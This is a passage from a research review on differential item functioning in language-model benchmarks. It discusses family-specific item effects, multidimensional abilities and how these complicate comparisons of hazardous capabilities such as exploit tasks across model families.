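Zheng and Yang also compared nearly tied models of the same family from different uploaders. On every benchmark except WinoGrande, these pairs reversed order about 10 points more often on low-DIF items than on random ones. Family DIF cannot favour one member of such a pair over the other, so choosing items by DIF must also change something else about the test. The increase in reversals was larger between families than within them, by 6.7 points on BBH and 18.0 points on MMLU-Pro, with HellaSwag and MMLU in between. These differences are better estimates of the effect of family membership than the full between-family increases, although Zheng and Yang made this comparison only after their main analysis.

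The size of the effect also depends on the method. When Zheng and Yang fitted a multidimensional logistic model directly instead of using the singular value decomposition, the excess over random subsets fell by more than half on BBH and MMLU. It remained larger than chance on the same four benchmarks and was still not significant on WinoGrande (2.7 points, p = 0.087). They did not repeat the within-family comparison with this method, so it is unclear how much of BBH's remaining 7.5 points is specific to families.

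Other checks changed the result less. Zheng and Yang compared the low-DIF items with random items that separated strong from weak models equally well, and the four benchmarks still showed an excess of 14 to 24 points. They also repeated the analysis nine times with different sets of models, for example keeping one model per uploader or leaving out each family in turn. The excess was significant every time on those four benchmarks, but on WinoGrande only without the Mistral and Mixtral models.

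Each family's average score was higher on the low-DIF items than on the full set for some benchmarks and lower for others. Gemma models, for example, scored an average of 2.0 points higher on MMLU's low-DIF items but 0.5 points lower on HellaSwag's. The results therefore do not support raising or lowering any family's scores across all benchmarks.

These results also do not show that the low-DIF ranking is correct. The full score is roughly the average of the scores on the kept and dropped halves, so if two models tie on the full test but one leads on the kept half, the other must lead on the dropped half. Zheng and Yang also tried replacing the kept items with the dropped items most similar to them in easiness and in the abilities they drew on. On MMLU, the replacements reversed 43.0% of near ties, slightly more than the low-DIF items did. So the order of two near-tied models from different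 families often depends on which half of the questions an evaluator uses.

The two halves may also measure different mixtures of abilities. On MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH, Zheng and Yang could find close replacements for less than 1% of the questions in the low-DIF test, where "close" means within half a logit on both easiness and predicted ability effects. Their adjustment cannot distinguish differences in how individual questions work for each family from differences in abilities that the two halves weight differently.

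### Which patterns replicate

Agreement between the two halves of uploaders was moderate but higher than chance. The typical correlation between a family's item effects in one half and in the other ranged from 0.31 on HellaSwag to 0.59 on BBH. Of the items in the top fifth by DIF in one half, 32% to 39% were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. Of the items in the top fifth in both halves, 44% to 73% had the same family with the largest advantage in each half.

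Most items with high DIF in one set of models did not have high DIF in the other, even though each benchmark had data from thousands of models. A list of suspect hacking tasks based on 35 models would probably be much less stable.

Results for groups of items were more dependable than results for single items. For each family, Zheng and Yang used half of the models to find the subjects or tasks on which the family did unusually well or badly, then checked the direction in the other half. The direction was the same in 58 of 60 cases. An evaluator may therefore learn more by checking whether a family does unexpectedly badly on a whole type of task than by testing tasks one at a time.

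WinoGrande's item effects replicated about as well as on the other benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.47, even though removing the items with the most DIF did not reverse the order of additional nearly tied models. Families can differ reliably on individual items without much effect on total scores, because advantages on some items can offset disadvantages on others.

Zheng and Yang looked for features of the questions that might explain the pattern. They paired 250 high-DIF items with 250 items of similar difficulty from the same subjects. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, labelled all 500 for ten features, such as calculation, negation and code, with no indication of which had high DIF. No feature was reliably more or less common among the high-DIF items. In GPT-5.5's labels, questions about space or time were 9.6 percentage points less common among the high-DIF items, but in GPT-5.4's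 labels the difference was only 0.8 points, and neither difference was significant. Because the paired items came from the same subject, the audit could not detect differences between subjects, where the family effects were most consistent. No human experts checked the labels.

### Differences within a family

Two models can differ sharply on individual tasks even if they share a base model. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 BBH items. OpenBuddy and Smaug, both built on Llama-3-70B, scored 64.97% and 64.85% overall, a difference of seven correct answers. OpenBuddy is better at putting adjectives in their usual order, while Smaug is better at working out the order of three objects from clues.

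To study such differences, Luo and colleagues use a latent space item response model, which adds one term to the Rasch model:

log odds of success = θ + β − distance.

Here β is the item's easiness. Each model and item has a position on a two-dimensional map, and the last term is the distance between the model and the item. If two models have the same θ, but one is 1 unit from an item and the other is 2.5 units away, the item is 1.5 logits harder for the more distant model. The fit uses no family labels or item categories. If a family's members were close together on the map, the same items would tend to be easy for all of them, but models of the same family can be far apart.

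OpenBuddy and Smaug are in the same family if families are defined by base model, but not if they are defined by developer. Under either definition, the same BBH task can be harder for one descendant of Llama-3-70B than for another.

On the maps, BBH's navigation puzzles also formed two separate clusters, one with the 145 puzzles whose correct answer is "No" and the other with the 105 whose answer is "Yes". Two variants of Mistral 7B had similar scores on a task about humorous misspellings, 109 and 113 out of 250, but one was about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points better when it was C.

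Luo and colleagues then added terms for how much each model gains or loses when the correct answer is, for example, "Yes" or B. Leaving these terms out of the scores moved two models that were only 14 correct answers apart by hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. In a separate test of 18 models on 2,399 items, the grouping was stronger when the evaluator compared the probabilities a model assigned to option labels than when it compared the full text of the options. Some apparent differences in difficulty may therefore come from the format and scoring of multiple-choice questions, and would not carry over to a task where a model must produce a working exploit.

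### Similar mistakes within and across families

*Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. Models from the same family were more alike in which questions they got right than models from different families. The average correlation between two models was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. The 0.53 mostly reflects that some questions are hard for all the models, and sharing a family adds a smaller amount.

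That comparison does not adjust for ability, so models from the same family may also look similar because they are about equally strong. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) adjusts for ability by fitting the two-parameter model first and then comparing the residuals. Of the 276 pairs among 24 models, the two with the most similar residuals were a pair of Phi models and a pair of Llama models. The models also grouped by family on one of the patterns in which questions they got right. This analysis was not planned in advance and covers few models, but its result is consistent with Zheng and Yang's.

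Wrong answers suggest that models share some difficulties across families and share more within them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on a Hugging Face leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% expected from random guessing. The rate was higher for models with the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size, but every pair on the leaderboard agreed more often than chance would predict, including pairs from different families.

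Questions that almost only one model family gets wrong seem to be rare. *RankLLM* (2026) tested 30 models on 35,550 questions and looked for those where a single family accounted for more than 90% of the failures, weighting stronger models' failures more heavily. It found 246 (0.69%), none of them among the 1,000 hardest. Ordinary DIF could still be present, because the 90% threshold would miss it. If one family solved a question 27% of the time and equally able models from other families solved it 50% of the time, every family would have plenty of failures.

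### Stable difficulties in a pooled sample

A result from April 2026 seems to contradict Zheng and Yang. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calculated the difficulty and discrimination of 1,000 MMLU-Pro items from 122 models by 17 developers, then recalculated both, leaving out one developer's models at a time. Difficulty is the share of models that solve the item. Discrimination is the correlation between a model's success on the item and its score on all the other items. The table shows how closely the new estimates correlate with the original ones when each of the five largest developers is left out.

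| Developer left out | Correlation for difficulty | Correlation for discrimination | Models removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.994 | 0.988 | 21 (17%) |
| Qwen | 0.995 | 0.990 | 27 (22%) |
| Google | 0.998 | 0.992 | 19 (16%) |
| Anthropic | 0.998 | 0.995 | 10 (8%) |
| Meta | 0.999 | 0.998 | 8 (7%) |

These correlations show that an evaluator who wants one difficulty for each item can leave out any one of the five developers and get nearly the same values. But invariance concerns how one developer's models compare with equally able models from the others, and these correlations mostly compare a sample with itself. Without OpenAI's models, for example, 101 of the original 122 remain, and their answers are used to calculate both sets of difficulties.

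The effect of removing a developer is easy to calculate. Let w be the developer's share of the models, p its models' success rate on an item, and q the success rate of all the other models. The pooled rate is (1 − w)q + wp, so removing the developer changes it by

w(q − p).

OpenAI supplies 17% of the models. If its models solve an item 80% of the time and the others solve it 50% of the time, removing them lowers the item's pooled success rate only from 55% to 50%.

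Large differences on many items can therefore barely change the correlation. The published counts of easy and hard items, which cover 72 of the models, suggest that success rates have a standard deviation of about 26 points across items. If OpenAI's success rate on an item typically differed from the other developers' rate by 17 points, beyond any constant gap, the leave-one-out correlation would still be about 0.994, the same as OpenAI's value in the table. The direct correlation between OpenAI's success rates and the others' would be only about 0.84.

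The calculation shows only that correlations above 0.99 are compatible with sizeable differences between OpenAI's models and all the others. The 17 points are not an estimate of DIF, because with 21 models chance alone could produce typical differences of about nine points, and stronger models gain more on some items than on others even without DIF. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* does not present its result as a test of invariance. It lists DIF analysis among the methods its data could support but does not include one.

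These two results are compatible. On MMLU-Pro, removing a developer's models from the sample barely changed the pooled item difficulties, but Zheng and Yang found that close comparisons between families still depended on the choice of items.

### People and chatbots

Differences can be much larger between groups that have less in common. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared six chatbots with 931 students on a 22-question chemistry test, and with more than 4,800 test-takers on the 40-question quantitative part of a university entrance exam. The chatbots were one older and one newer model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each chatbot took both exams 20 times.

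Logistic regression flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions and ten of the 40 entrance-exam questions as showing both a significant difference and a meaningful improvement in fit. Half of the flagged questions favoured the chatbots and the other half favoured people. Average scores on the chemistry test were close, at 76% for chatbots and 71% for students. But chatbots answered question 16 correctly 92% of the time, compared with 43% for students, and question 7 only 67% of the time, compared with 97% for students. Both gaps are about 2.7 logits, in opposite directions.

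The Mantel–Haenszel test flagged many more questions, 46 of the 62. The published tables give opposite directions for all 20 questions that both methods flagged. The Mantel–Haenszel table lists question 6 in chemistry as favouring the chatbots, although 92% of students got it right and the chatbots did so in only 48% of attempts. Reversed labels in one of the tables seem a more likely explanation than disagreement between the methods, which is how Zeinfeld and colleagues interpret the results.

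To check for false positives, they replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times and reran the tests. Logistic regression never flagged an entrance-exam question, but it flagged three chemistry questions more than 10% of the time. Question 5, one of those three, was among the original ten. Success on it was only weakly related to success on the rest of the test, so their final rule excludes it, leaving nine.

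This check probably understates the error rate for chatbots, because each student in the random groups was a different person, while the 120 chatbot attempts came from only six models. The largest gaps are hard to explain by chance, but the number of flagged questions is uncertain.

The share of flagged items cannot be compared directly with Zheng and Yang's results, because they rank items by DIF instead of counting significant ones. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) also found large shares in translated benchmarks, with significant DIF on an average of 32% of MMLU items and 48% of items in a mathematics benchmark across languages. DIF may be larger between languages, or between models and people, than between model families, but nobody has measured all three with the same method.

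### Which models the evidence covers

The evidence for DIF between families comes mainly from older open-weight models. Zheng and Yang took their data from RouterEval, a collection published in 2025, so they could not include newer models. Their five families include none from OpenAI, Anthropic, or the Chinese developers whose models the official hacking comparisons cover (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot). Luo and colleagues' main data come from Hugging Face's 2024 leaderboard. The models they use as examples have 7 to 70 billion parameters, and one model in their scoring experiment has only 360 million.

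Studies of newer commercial models do not test whether item difficulties shift between families. Zeinfeld and colleagues pooled the three companies' chatbots and compared them with people, not with each other. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, with three newer Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option more often than expected by chance. The result for Claude Opus 4.7 was not significant, with only 12 shared wrong answers. So models from both developers tend to choose the same wrong answer on some questions, but this does not show whether other questions are harder for one developer's models at equal ability.

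It is hard to predict how the findings would change for frontier models. A preference for option A or for "No" may matter less in models that reason at length before answering. Many MMLU-Pro questions are also now too easy to reveal much: 373 of the 1,000 items were solved by at least 80% of the 72 models sampled, but not by all of them. But developers now train their models on different kinds of long tasks, which could make some agent tasks much easier for one family than for another.

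The April 2026 data would allow a first test because they include answers from 21 OpenAI models and 19 Google models to the same 1,000 questions. With this many models and the success rates in the earlier Mantel–Haenszel example, a difference on a single question would have to be about 1.4 logits to be significant, and larger after correcting for 1,000 tests. Comparing groups of questions, as Zheng and Yang did with subjects and tasks, could reveal smaller differences.

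## Does a family difference reveal a flawed task or a second capability?

A task that shows DIF may be working as its designers intended. Around 1990, psychometricians argued that DIF usually arises because a task draws on more than one ability, and the groups differ in an ability that the matching score leaves out. On this view, the task is flawed if that ability isn't part of the capability the evaluator wants to measure.

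### Two abilities in one task

*A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items* (Shealy and Stout, 1991) separates the "target ability" a test is supposed to measure from "nuisance determinants" that also affect success. One example is a mathematics test whose word problems require sophisticated English. Students who learned English as a second language may do worse on them than native speakers who are equally good at mathematics.

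DIF of this kind occurs only when the groups differ in the nuisance ability at the same level of the target ability and the item also draws on the nuisance ability. Shealy and Stout call the first condition the potential for bias, which is "expressed" only if the second also holds. Ackerman and Ma (2024) therefore call the combination a "perfect storm" in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*.

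Consider an exploit task that requires a model to read code and also to reason about memory layout, meaning where a running program keeps its data. In multidimensional IRT,

log odds of success = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d,

where θ₁ is code reading, θ₂ is memory-layout reasoning, a₁ and a₂ are the task's weights on them, and d is its easiness. The formula has no term for the developer, so two models with the same pair of abilities have the same chance of success whoever built them.

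Now suppose an evaluator matches models on code reading alone. For a model from family A and one from family B with the same θ₁, the difference in log odds is

(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ᴬ + d) − (a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ᴮ + d) = a₂(θ₂ᴬ − θ₂ᴮ).

The DIF equals the task's weight on memory-layout reasoning times the gap between the families in that ability. With a weight of 0.8 and a gap of one, the task is 0.8 logits harder for family B. If family A's model succeeds 50% of the time, family B's succeeds 31% of the time. A difference of 0.8 logits is about 1.9 on the ETS delta scale, well above the cut-off of 1.5 for strong DIF.

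This calculation compares two typical models. If memory-layout reasoning also varies within each family, with a standard deviation of one, averaging over the models reduces the difference between the families' curves to about 0.72 logits.

### The gap at equal code reading

The gap that matters is the one between models with equal code reading, and it can differ from the gap between the family averages. Ackerman and Ma give a formula for it, which assumes that memory-layout reasoning rises in a straight line with code reading in each family:

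gap = (μ₂ᴬ − μ₂ᴮ) + sᴬ(θ₁ − μ₁ᴬ) − sᴮ(θ₁ − μ₁ᴮ).

Here μ is a family's average on an ability, and s is the rise in memory-layout reasoning for each unit of code reading.

Suppose both families average zero on memory-layout reasoning, but family A averages 1 on code reading and family B averages −1. If s is 0.4 in both families, the gap is 0.4(θ₁ − 1) − 0.4(θ₁ + 1) = −0.8, so family A's models are on average 0.8 units worse at memory-layout reasoning than family B's models with the same code-reading ability. This happens because a model at θ₁ = 0 is below average for family A but above average for family B, and models above their family's average in code reading tend to be above it in memory-layout reasoning too. If memory-layout reasoning has a weight of 0.8 in the exploit task, the task would look 0.64 logits easier for family B.

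The DIF in this example is uniform because the gap is the same at every level of code reading. If the slopes differ, the gap changes with θ₁ and the DIF is non-uniform. For example, with slopes of 0.8 and 0.2 and all averages at zero, the gap is 0.6θ₁. The exploit task then favours family A by 0.48 logits at θ₁ = 1 and family B by the same amount at θ₁ = −1.

DIF can also arise between groups with identical abilities if they solve the problem in different ways. Ackerman and Ma simulated two groups of 1,000 people with the same distribution of two abilities and gave them 30 questions. On most questions, strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other. On four questions, this was true for only one group, and the other needed both abilities. In 100 simulated runs, the Mantel–Haenszel test and SIBTEST flagged three of those four questions 65% to 85% of the time. The fourth discriminated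 too weakly for the difference to matter much. Ackerman had earlier found that this kind of DIF remains even when the analyst matches test-takers on both abilities. Something similar could happen if one family's models look for a vulnerability by running a program on thousands of inputs while another family's models reason from the source code.

### Which tasks stand out depends on the rest of the test

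Evaluators cannot observe code reading directly, so they match on the total score or on an ability estimated from all the tasks. If every task had the same weights on the two abilities, the total would reflect that mixture, no task would show DIF, and Family B's weakness in memory-layout reasoning would appear as impact. A task shows DIF only if its mixture of abilities differs from the whole test's.

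Suppose a test has 20 equally difficult tasks, and each draws on just one of the two abilities with a weight of 1. At equal code-reading ability, family B's models are one unit worse at memory-layout reasoning. The table gives the approximate DIF after matching on total score.

| Code-reading tasks | Memory-layout tasks | Code-reading tasks look | Memory-layout tasks look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 0.1 logits easier for B | 0.9 logits harder for B |
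| 10 | 10 | 0.5 logits easier for B | 0.5 logits harder for B |
| 2 | 18 | 0.9 logits easier for B | 0.1 logits harder for B |

The more memory-layout tasks a test has, the better a family B model must be at code reading to reach the same total. Whichever kind of task is rare looks faulty. Purification would remove the two memory-layout tasks from the first test and the two code-reading tasks from the last, even though neither family's abilities change from test to test.

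Ackerman and Ma report a 1994 simulation by Ackerman and Evans that illustrates the same point with standard tests. The first of the 30 items drew only on one ability (X), and each later item drew a little more on another (Y). One group of 1,000 people was on average two units better at X, and another group of 500 was on average two units better at Y.

| Test-takers matched on | Items consistently flagged |
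|---|---|
| X | 9 to 30 |
| Y | 1 to 23 |
| Total score | 1 to 9 and 22 to 30 |
| Both X and Y | None |

The responses were the same in every row. Ackerman and Evans could produce the last row only because they had simulated the data, so they knew everyone's true abilities and could sort people into an 8 × 8 grid. An evaluator of AI models has only estimates of the abilities, and with a few dozen models, most cells of that grid would be empty.

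The same problem affects linking. When an analyst fits a single ability to data that depend on two, the estimate is a weighted mixture of both, which Ackerman and Ma call the reference composite. The weights depend on the group as well as the items, because an ability that varies more within a group gets more weight. If an analyst fits the families separately, "ability" can therefore mean mostly code reading in one and mostly memory-layout reasoning in the other. Mean-difference linking cannot correct for this, because it only shifts one scale by a constant.

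### Part of the hazard, or a nuisance

Suppose a hacking test has 100 tasks, and 20 of them need memory-layout reasoning with a weight of 0.8. Models from families A and B that are equally good at reading code solve half of the other 80. On the 20, A's models succeed 50% of the time and B's 31%, so their expected total scores are 50% and 46%. Without the 20 tasks, both families score 50%.

If the evaluator wants to know which models can build working exploits, memory-layout reasoning is part of the hazard. The four-point gap is then evidence that family A's models are more dangerous, and deleting the tasks would discard that evidence. This mistake is easy to make because the tasks would fail an ordinary DIF test.

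Suppose instead that the 20 tasks need no memory-layout reasoning but require the answer in an unusual format, which family B's models are worse at following. If the weight and the gap were the same, the responses would be identical. But an attacker could correct the format by hand, so the 46% would underestimate how much family B's models could help, and keeping the tasks would bias the comparison.

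No statistical test can distinguish a flawed task from a second capability using the responses alone. Shealy and Stout's procedure requires a "valid subtest", a set of items that measure only the target ability. They call the question of how to identify one "extremely difficult to frame philosophically" and say it is really about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Researchers have to choose the items using expert opinion, or data that come at least partly from outside the test.

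Ackerman's 1992 "validity sector" expresses such a judgement geometrically. Each item is drawn as an arrow whose direction shows the mix of abilities it draws on. An item that draws only on code reading points at 0°, one that draws only on memory-layout reasoning points at 90°, and an exploit task with weights of 1 on code reading and 0.8 on memory-layout reasoning points at about 39°. Experts decide which range of directions counts as valid, and analysts examine items outside it for DIF. According to Ackerman and Ma, a sector 30° to 45° wide encloses the items of most standardised tests. The exploit task would fall inside a sector from 0° to 45° but outside one from 0° to 30°.

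Experts often cannot explain why an item shows DIF. Ackerman and Ma recall that a large testing company sometimes gave its content editors a mix of flagged and unflagged items without saying which were which. Ackerman and Ma also reprint four items whose results the item writers found very hard to explain.

Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, offer a reason for this difficulty. They studied 42,180 English and mathematics items written for American school tests in grades 3 to 11. They trained language models to predict an item's DIF from its text, then used an attribution method to find the words that most influenced the predictions. Many of those words reflected minor subtopics that the test's blueprint includes by design. An item on such a subtopic can show DIF because the groups differ in a legitimate part of the subject, so a reviewer looking for unfair content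 finds nothing wrong.

Across eight pairs of groups, predictions from the text explained only 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF. The models' input also left out the reading or listening passages that went with 37% of the items. The item writers had already followed guidelines for removing irrelevant content, so obvious flaws were probably rare. In the comparison of boys and girls, only 6% of items reached the cut-off for moderate DIF. Hazardous-capability tests seldom get that much screening, so more of their DIF may come from faults in the items.

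An evaluator can check a family difference against the test's blueprint, which lists the skills the test is meant to measure. If the designers of a hacking test listed memory-layout reasoning before they saw any results, DIF on tasks that require it is a reason to examine that skill separately. If no listed skill explains why a task is harder for one family, the task is more likely to be flawed.

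### How many abilities researchers find

If language models differed in only one ability, a second ability could not explain any DIF. Researchers disagree widely about the number.

| Study | Models | Test material | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues | More than 4,000 | Six benchmarks | One general, plus one for each benchmark |
| Ai2 | 100 | 16 benchmarks | Two |
| Zheng and Yang | 1,823 to 5,000 | One benchmark at a time | 8 to 128 |
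| Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues | 15 | 63 tasks | 18, fixed in advance |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41 | Three mathematics benchmarks | 35, fixed in advance |

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these factor studies. It covers models submitted to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, with six benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics, graduate-level science, multistep reasoning and general knowledge. Hardy and colleagues fitted six possible factor structures to repeated samples of items and checked how well each predicted answers left out of the fit. They measured this by AUC, the chance that the predictions rank a random success above a random failure.

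A statistical model with a single general ability reached an AUC of 0.90. One with six unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark, reached 0.95 but could not explain why AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor model, in which each item draws on a general ability and on one specific to its benchmark. It also reached 0.95 and fitted the correlations between items much better. Allowing the six specific abilities to correlate improved that fit slightly, but the AUC fell to 0.77, a sign of overfitting.

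None of the six structures was adequate, because in all of them some pairs of items remained more closely related than the abilities could explain. The flexible structures also fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned items to benchmarks at random, so benchmark names only partly describe what the items have in common. Any ability missing from the structure could produce DIF if families differ in it.

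Hardy and colleagues also divided the variation in benchmark scores among its sources. Differences in benchmark difficulty made up 43%. About 9% was associated with contributors, a grouping based on who submitted a model and how well they documented it. Architecture, the closest category to a model family, accounted for 4%, and the type of post-training for 2%.

The 9% means that some contributors' models scored higher across the benchmarks in general, which could be a real difference in ability, so it does not measure DIF. A closer analogue of DIF is the interaction between group and benchmark, where a group does unusually well on some benchmarks and badly on others. This interaction was 3.7% for contributors and 2.9% for architectures. For architectures, the benchmark-specific part was more than two thirds as large as the general part. These figures concern whole benchmarks and cannot show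 differences on single items.

Post-training may explain some of these uneven profiles. Hardy and colleagues compared models with and without a chat template, the formatting that marks turns in a conversation. After adjusting for size and contributor, they found that models with a template were much better on the ability specific to instruction following (+1.82) and worse on the one specific to multistep "soft" reasoning (−1.03). The data are observational, so the template may not be the cause. But if families differ in post-training, a task with a strong instruction-following component could show DIF even after an evaluator matches models on general ability.

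Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analysed 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten benchmarks in Ai2's safety suite. Without labels separating the two groups, the method found two main abilities, general reasoning and safety, and repeated runs gave the same result.

Some benchmarks tracked an ability other than the one they were labelled as measuring. BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and only −0.06 with safety. If an evaluator matched two families on safety, BBQ questions would therefore seem to favour the family that reasons better. WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning. The correlation was negative because Ai2 scored a model higher when it did not supply the dangerous knowledge, whether it refused or didn't know. Stewart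 and colleagues found that a single dimension is not enough for HarmBench either, though their exploratory fits do not identify the additional dimensions.

### Why the numbers disagree

The ADeLe Team, which promotes a system of predefined scales, lists three earlier results that disagree on the number of abilities. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, Ilic found one the same year, and Burnham of Epoch AI found two in 2025. The team attributes the disagreement to changing sets of models and narrow sets of benchmarks. Factor analysis detects an ability only when test-takers differ in it, so it misses any ability that nearly all models have or nearly all lack.

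Ackerman and Ma describe the same effect in schools. A mathematics test with fourth-grade story problems measures both reading and mathematics in a fourth-grade class where some children read poorly, but mostly mathematics in a fifth-grade class where everyone reads well enough. By the same reasoning, a skill needed for cyberattacks could be absent from one year's factor analysis because no model has it, and appear the next year when one developer's models acquire it. It would probably show up first as DIF in that developer's favour.

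The abilities a study finds depend just as much on its choice of benchmarks. Ai2 identified safety as a main ability after including ten safety benchmarks, and its researchers caution that a different mix could produce different abilities. Hardy and colleagues used no safety benchmarks, so they could not have found a safety ability.

The number of dimensions also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Two can summarise the main differences among 16 benchmarks, while predicting individual answers as well as possible may take dozens for one benchmark. Zheng and Yang chose their numbers for predictive accuracy, which partly explains why they are so much larger.

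Burnham's result in "Benchmark scores = general capability + claudiness", named after Anthropic's Claude models, illustrates how hard it can be to separate abilities from families. If one family is unusual in some way, the difference may appear as an ability in a factor analysis, while a DIF analysis of the same scores would identify tasks that favour that family. Neither analysis would establish whether the difference reflects a useful skill.

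### Abilities fixed in advance

The alternative is to define the abilities before looking at any responses. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) provides rubrics for 18 kinds of demand that a task can make, including logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A language model applied all 18 to 16,108 questions.

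A model's ability on each scale comes from how its success rate falls as the demand rises. Unlike an IRT estimate, it therefore does not depend on which other models took the test. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would predict failure and attribute it to the second scale, where the demand is 4 and the ability is only 2.

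The profiles predict individual results fairly well. For the 15 models in the study, the AUC was between 0.78 and 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and between 0.73 and 0.85 on unfamiliar tasks. The models were OpenAI models, Meta's Llama models, and Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Two of the 18 scales, and a separate 0-to-100 rating, cover features that make a question easier or harder without changing the abilities its designers meant to test. Atypicality is how unusual a question is, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. Volume is how much work the question contains. Ten simple additions scored as one item are harder than one addition but require no more mathematical skill. Unguessability, the separate rating, is low for multiple-choice questions and high for open-ended ones.

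These ratings could help an evaluator interpret DIF because they do not come from the models' responses. If the tasks that are harder for one family have unusually high atypicality, memorisation by the other family is a plausible explanation. If those tasks instead demand a lot of logical reasoning, a real difference in ability is more likely. But the rubrics give a task the same demands for every model, so the method assumes, without testing, that demands are invariant across families.

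A demand can predict success on a task without being part of the hazard being assessed. Unguessability, for example, improves predictions because answer format affects success, but it is not a dangerous capability. The ADeLe Team argues that the initial choice of scales matters little if predictive models can select the relevant ones. That is reasonable for forecasting results, but a hazard assessment also has to exclude some demands that predict success well.

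### One score or a profile

The best argument for a single score is that models strong on one benchmark are usually strong on the others. In Hardy and colleagues' data, larger models had more general ability, and this relationship was stable across contributors, with a reliability of 0.97. Most benchmark-specific abilities had a weak or unreliable relationship with size. A ranking by general ability also correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's ranking.

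A simple average can be the better choice for ranking models. Ai2 found that the average ranked them by their performance on held-out questions slightly more accurately than the lab's own two-ability method did. The two-ability method was better at predicting whether a particular model would answer a particular question correctly. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method based on the model's benchmark average.

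Single scores are less dependable near the top of a leaderboard. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by general ability, only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. If the two rankings differed only by random noise, a correlation of 0.86 would leave nearly half of the top 1% in place. The best leaderboard scores therefore seem to depend heavily on something other than general ability, such as training for those benchmarks. This matters for comparisons of hazardous capability, which mostly involve the strongest models, though those models may not show the same pattern as a leaderboard of open-weight models.

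The general factor may be partly an artefact. Hardy and colleagues note that bifactor models tend to exaggerate general factors and absorb unexplained relationships between items in data from people. Nobody has established whether this also happens with language models.

Profiles avoid some of these problems but need much more data. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities and estimated them for 41 models. For 18 of the abilities, the estimates correlated above 0.7 with the models' accuracy on the relevant questions in at least two of three benchmarks. The weak correlations came from abilities with fewer than ten questions in a benchmark. A hacking test with 40 tasks could cover only four abilities with ten tasks each, unless tasks counted toward several abilities.

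Zhang and colleagues also compared the estimates across three benchmarks. Of the 19 abilities with enough questions in all three, 14 had correlations above 0.5 for every pair of benchmarks. This is limited support for a detailed profile, because the correlations would also be high if mathematics were one ability. A strong model would then rank highly on all 35 estimated abilities in every benchmark. A better test would remove overall ability first and then check whether the remaining strengths and weaknesses agree across benchmarks.

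For hazardous capabilities, the choice between a single score and a profile depends on how the abilities combine in an attack. An average overstates the risk if an attack needs every skill and the model lacks one. It can also understate the risk when one narrow skill is enough because a human attacker can supply the rest.

### Stating the theory of capability first

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that evaluators should make such assumptions explicit before they interpret a score. Even a plain average rests on the theory that every question is equally informative about capability, and the two-parameter model rests on a different theory.

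Another theory they discuss treats capability as a list of skills that a model either has or lacks. In one version, a task requires all of its skills. Suppose a model with both code reading and memory-layout reasoning solves the exploit task 90% of the time, and a model that lacks either one solves it 5% of the time. Suppose also that, among models that can read code, 80% of family A's and 40% of family B's can reason about memory layout. The models that can read code will then succeed 73% of the time in family A and 39% in family B. Models that cannot read code will succeed 5% of the time in both families.

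The additive formula from the start of this section instead predicts a gap of 0.8 logits at every level of code reading. An evaluator with enough models could check which pattern the responses follow. The responses can therefore be evidence against a theory of how abilities combine, though they cannot establish which abilities are part of the hazard.

A theory also has to cover features that evaluators would like to ignore, such as a question's wording. Jo and Wilson add a term for wording and assume that its effect averages zero over all the question's natural phrasings. Without some such assumption, evaluators could mistake the effect of wording for difficulty or ability. Most benchmarks use one phrasing per question, so evaluators cannot check the assumption from the scores.

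Jo and Wilson do not think any one theory is best, and propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators record and justify their choices. Two institutes could still disagree about whether memory-layout reasoning counts, but readers would see that the disagreement was about the definition of the hazard rather than the models. It also matters when the definition is chosen, because a developer who chooses it after seeing the results could classify any task its models fail, or any dangerous task they pass, as a test of something else.

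## What makes a task easier for one family than for another?

Model families differ in many ways at once, so finding out why a task is easier for one of them requires an experiment that changes only one thing, such as the tokenizer. Researchers have run such experiments for only some of the possible causes.

| Possible cause | Type of evidence | What shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test items | Controlled experiments | The leaked items, and often the rest of the benchmark |
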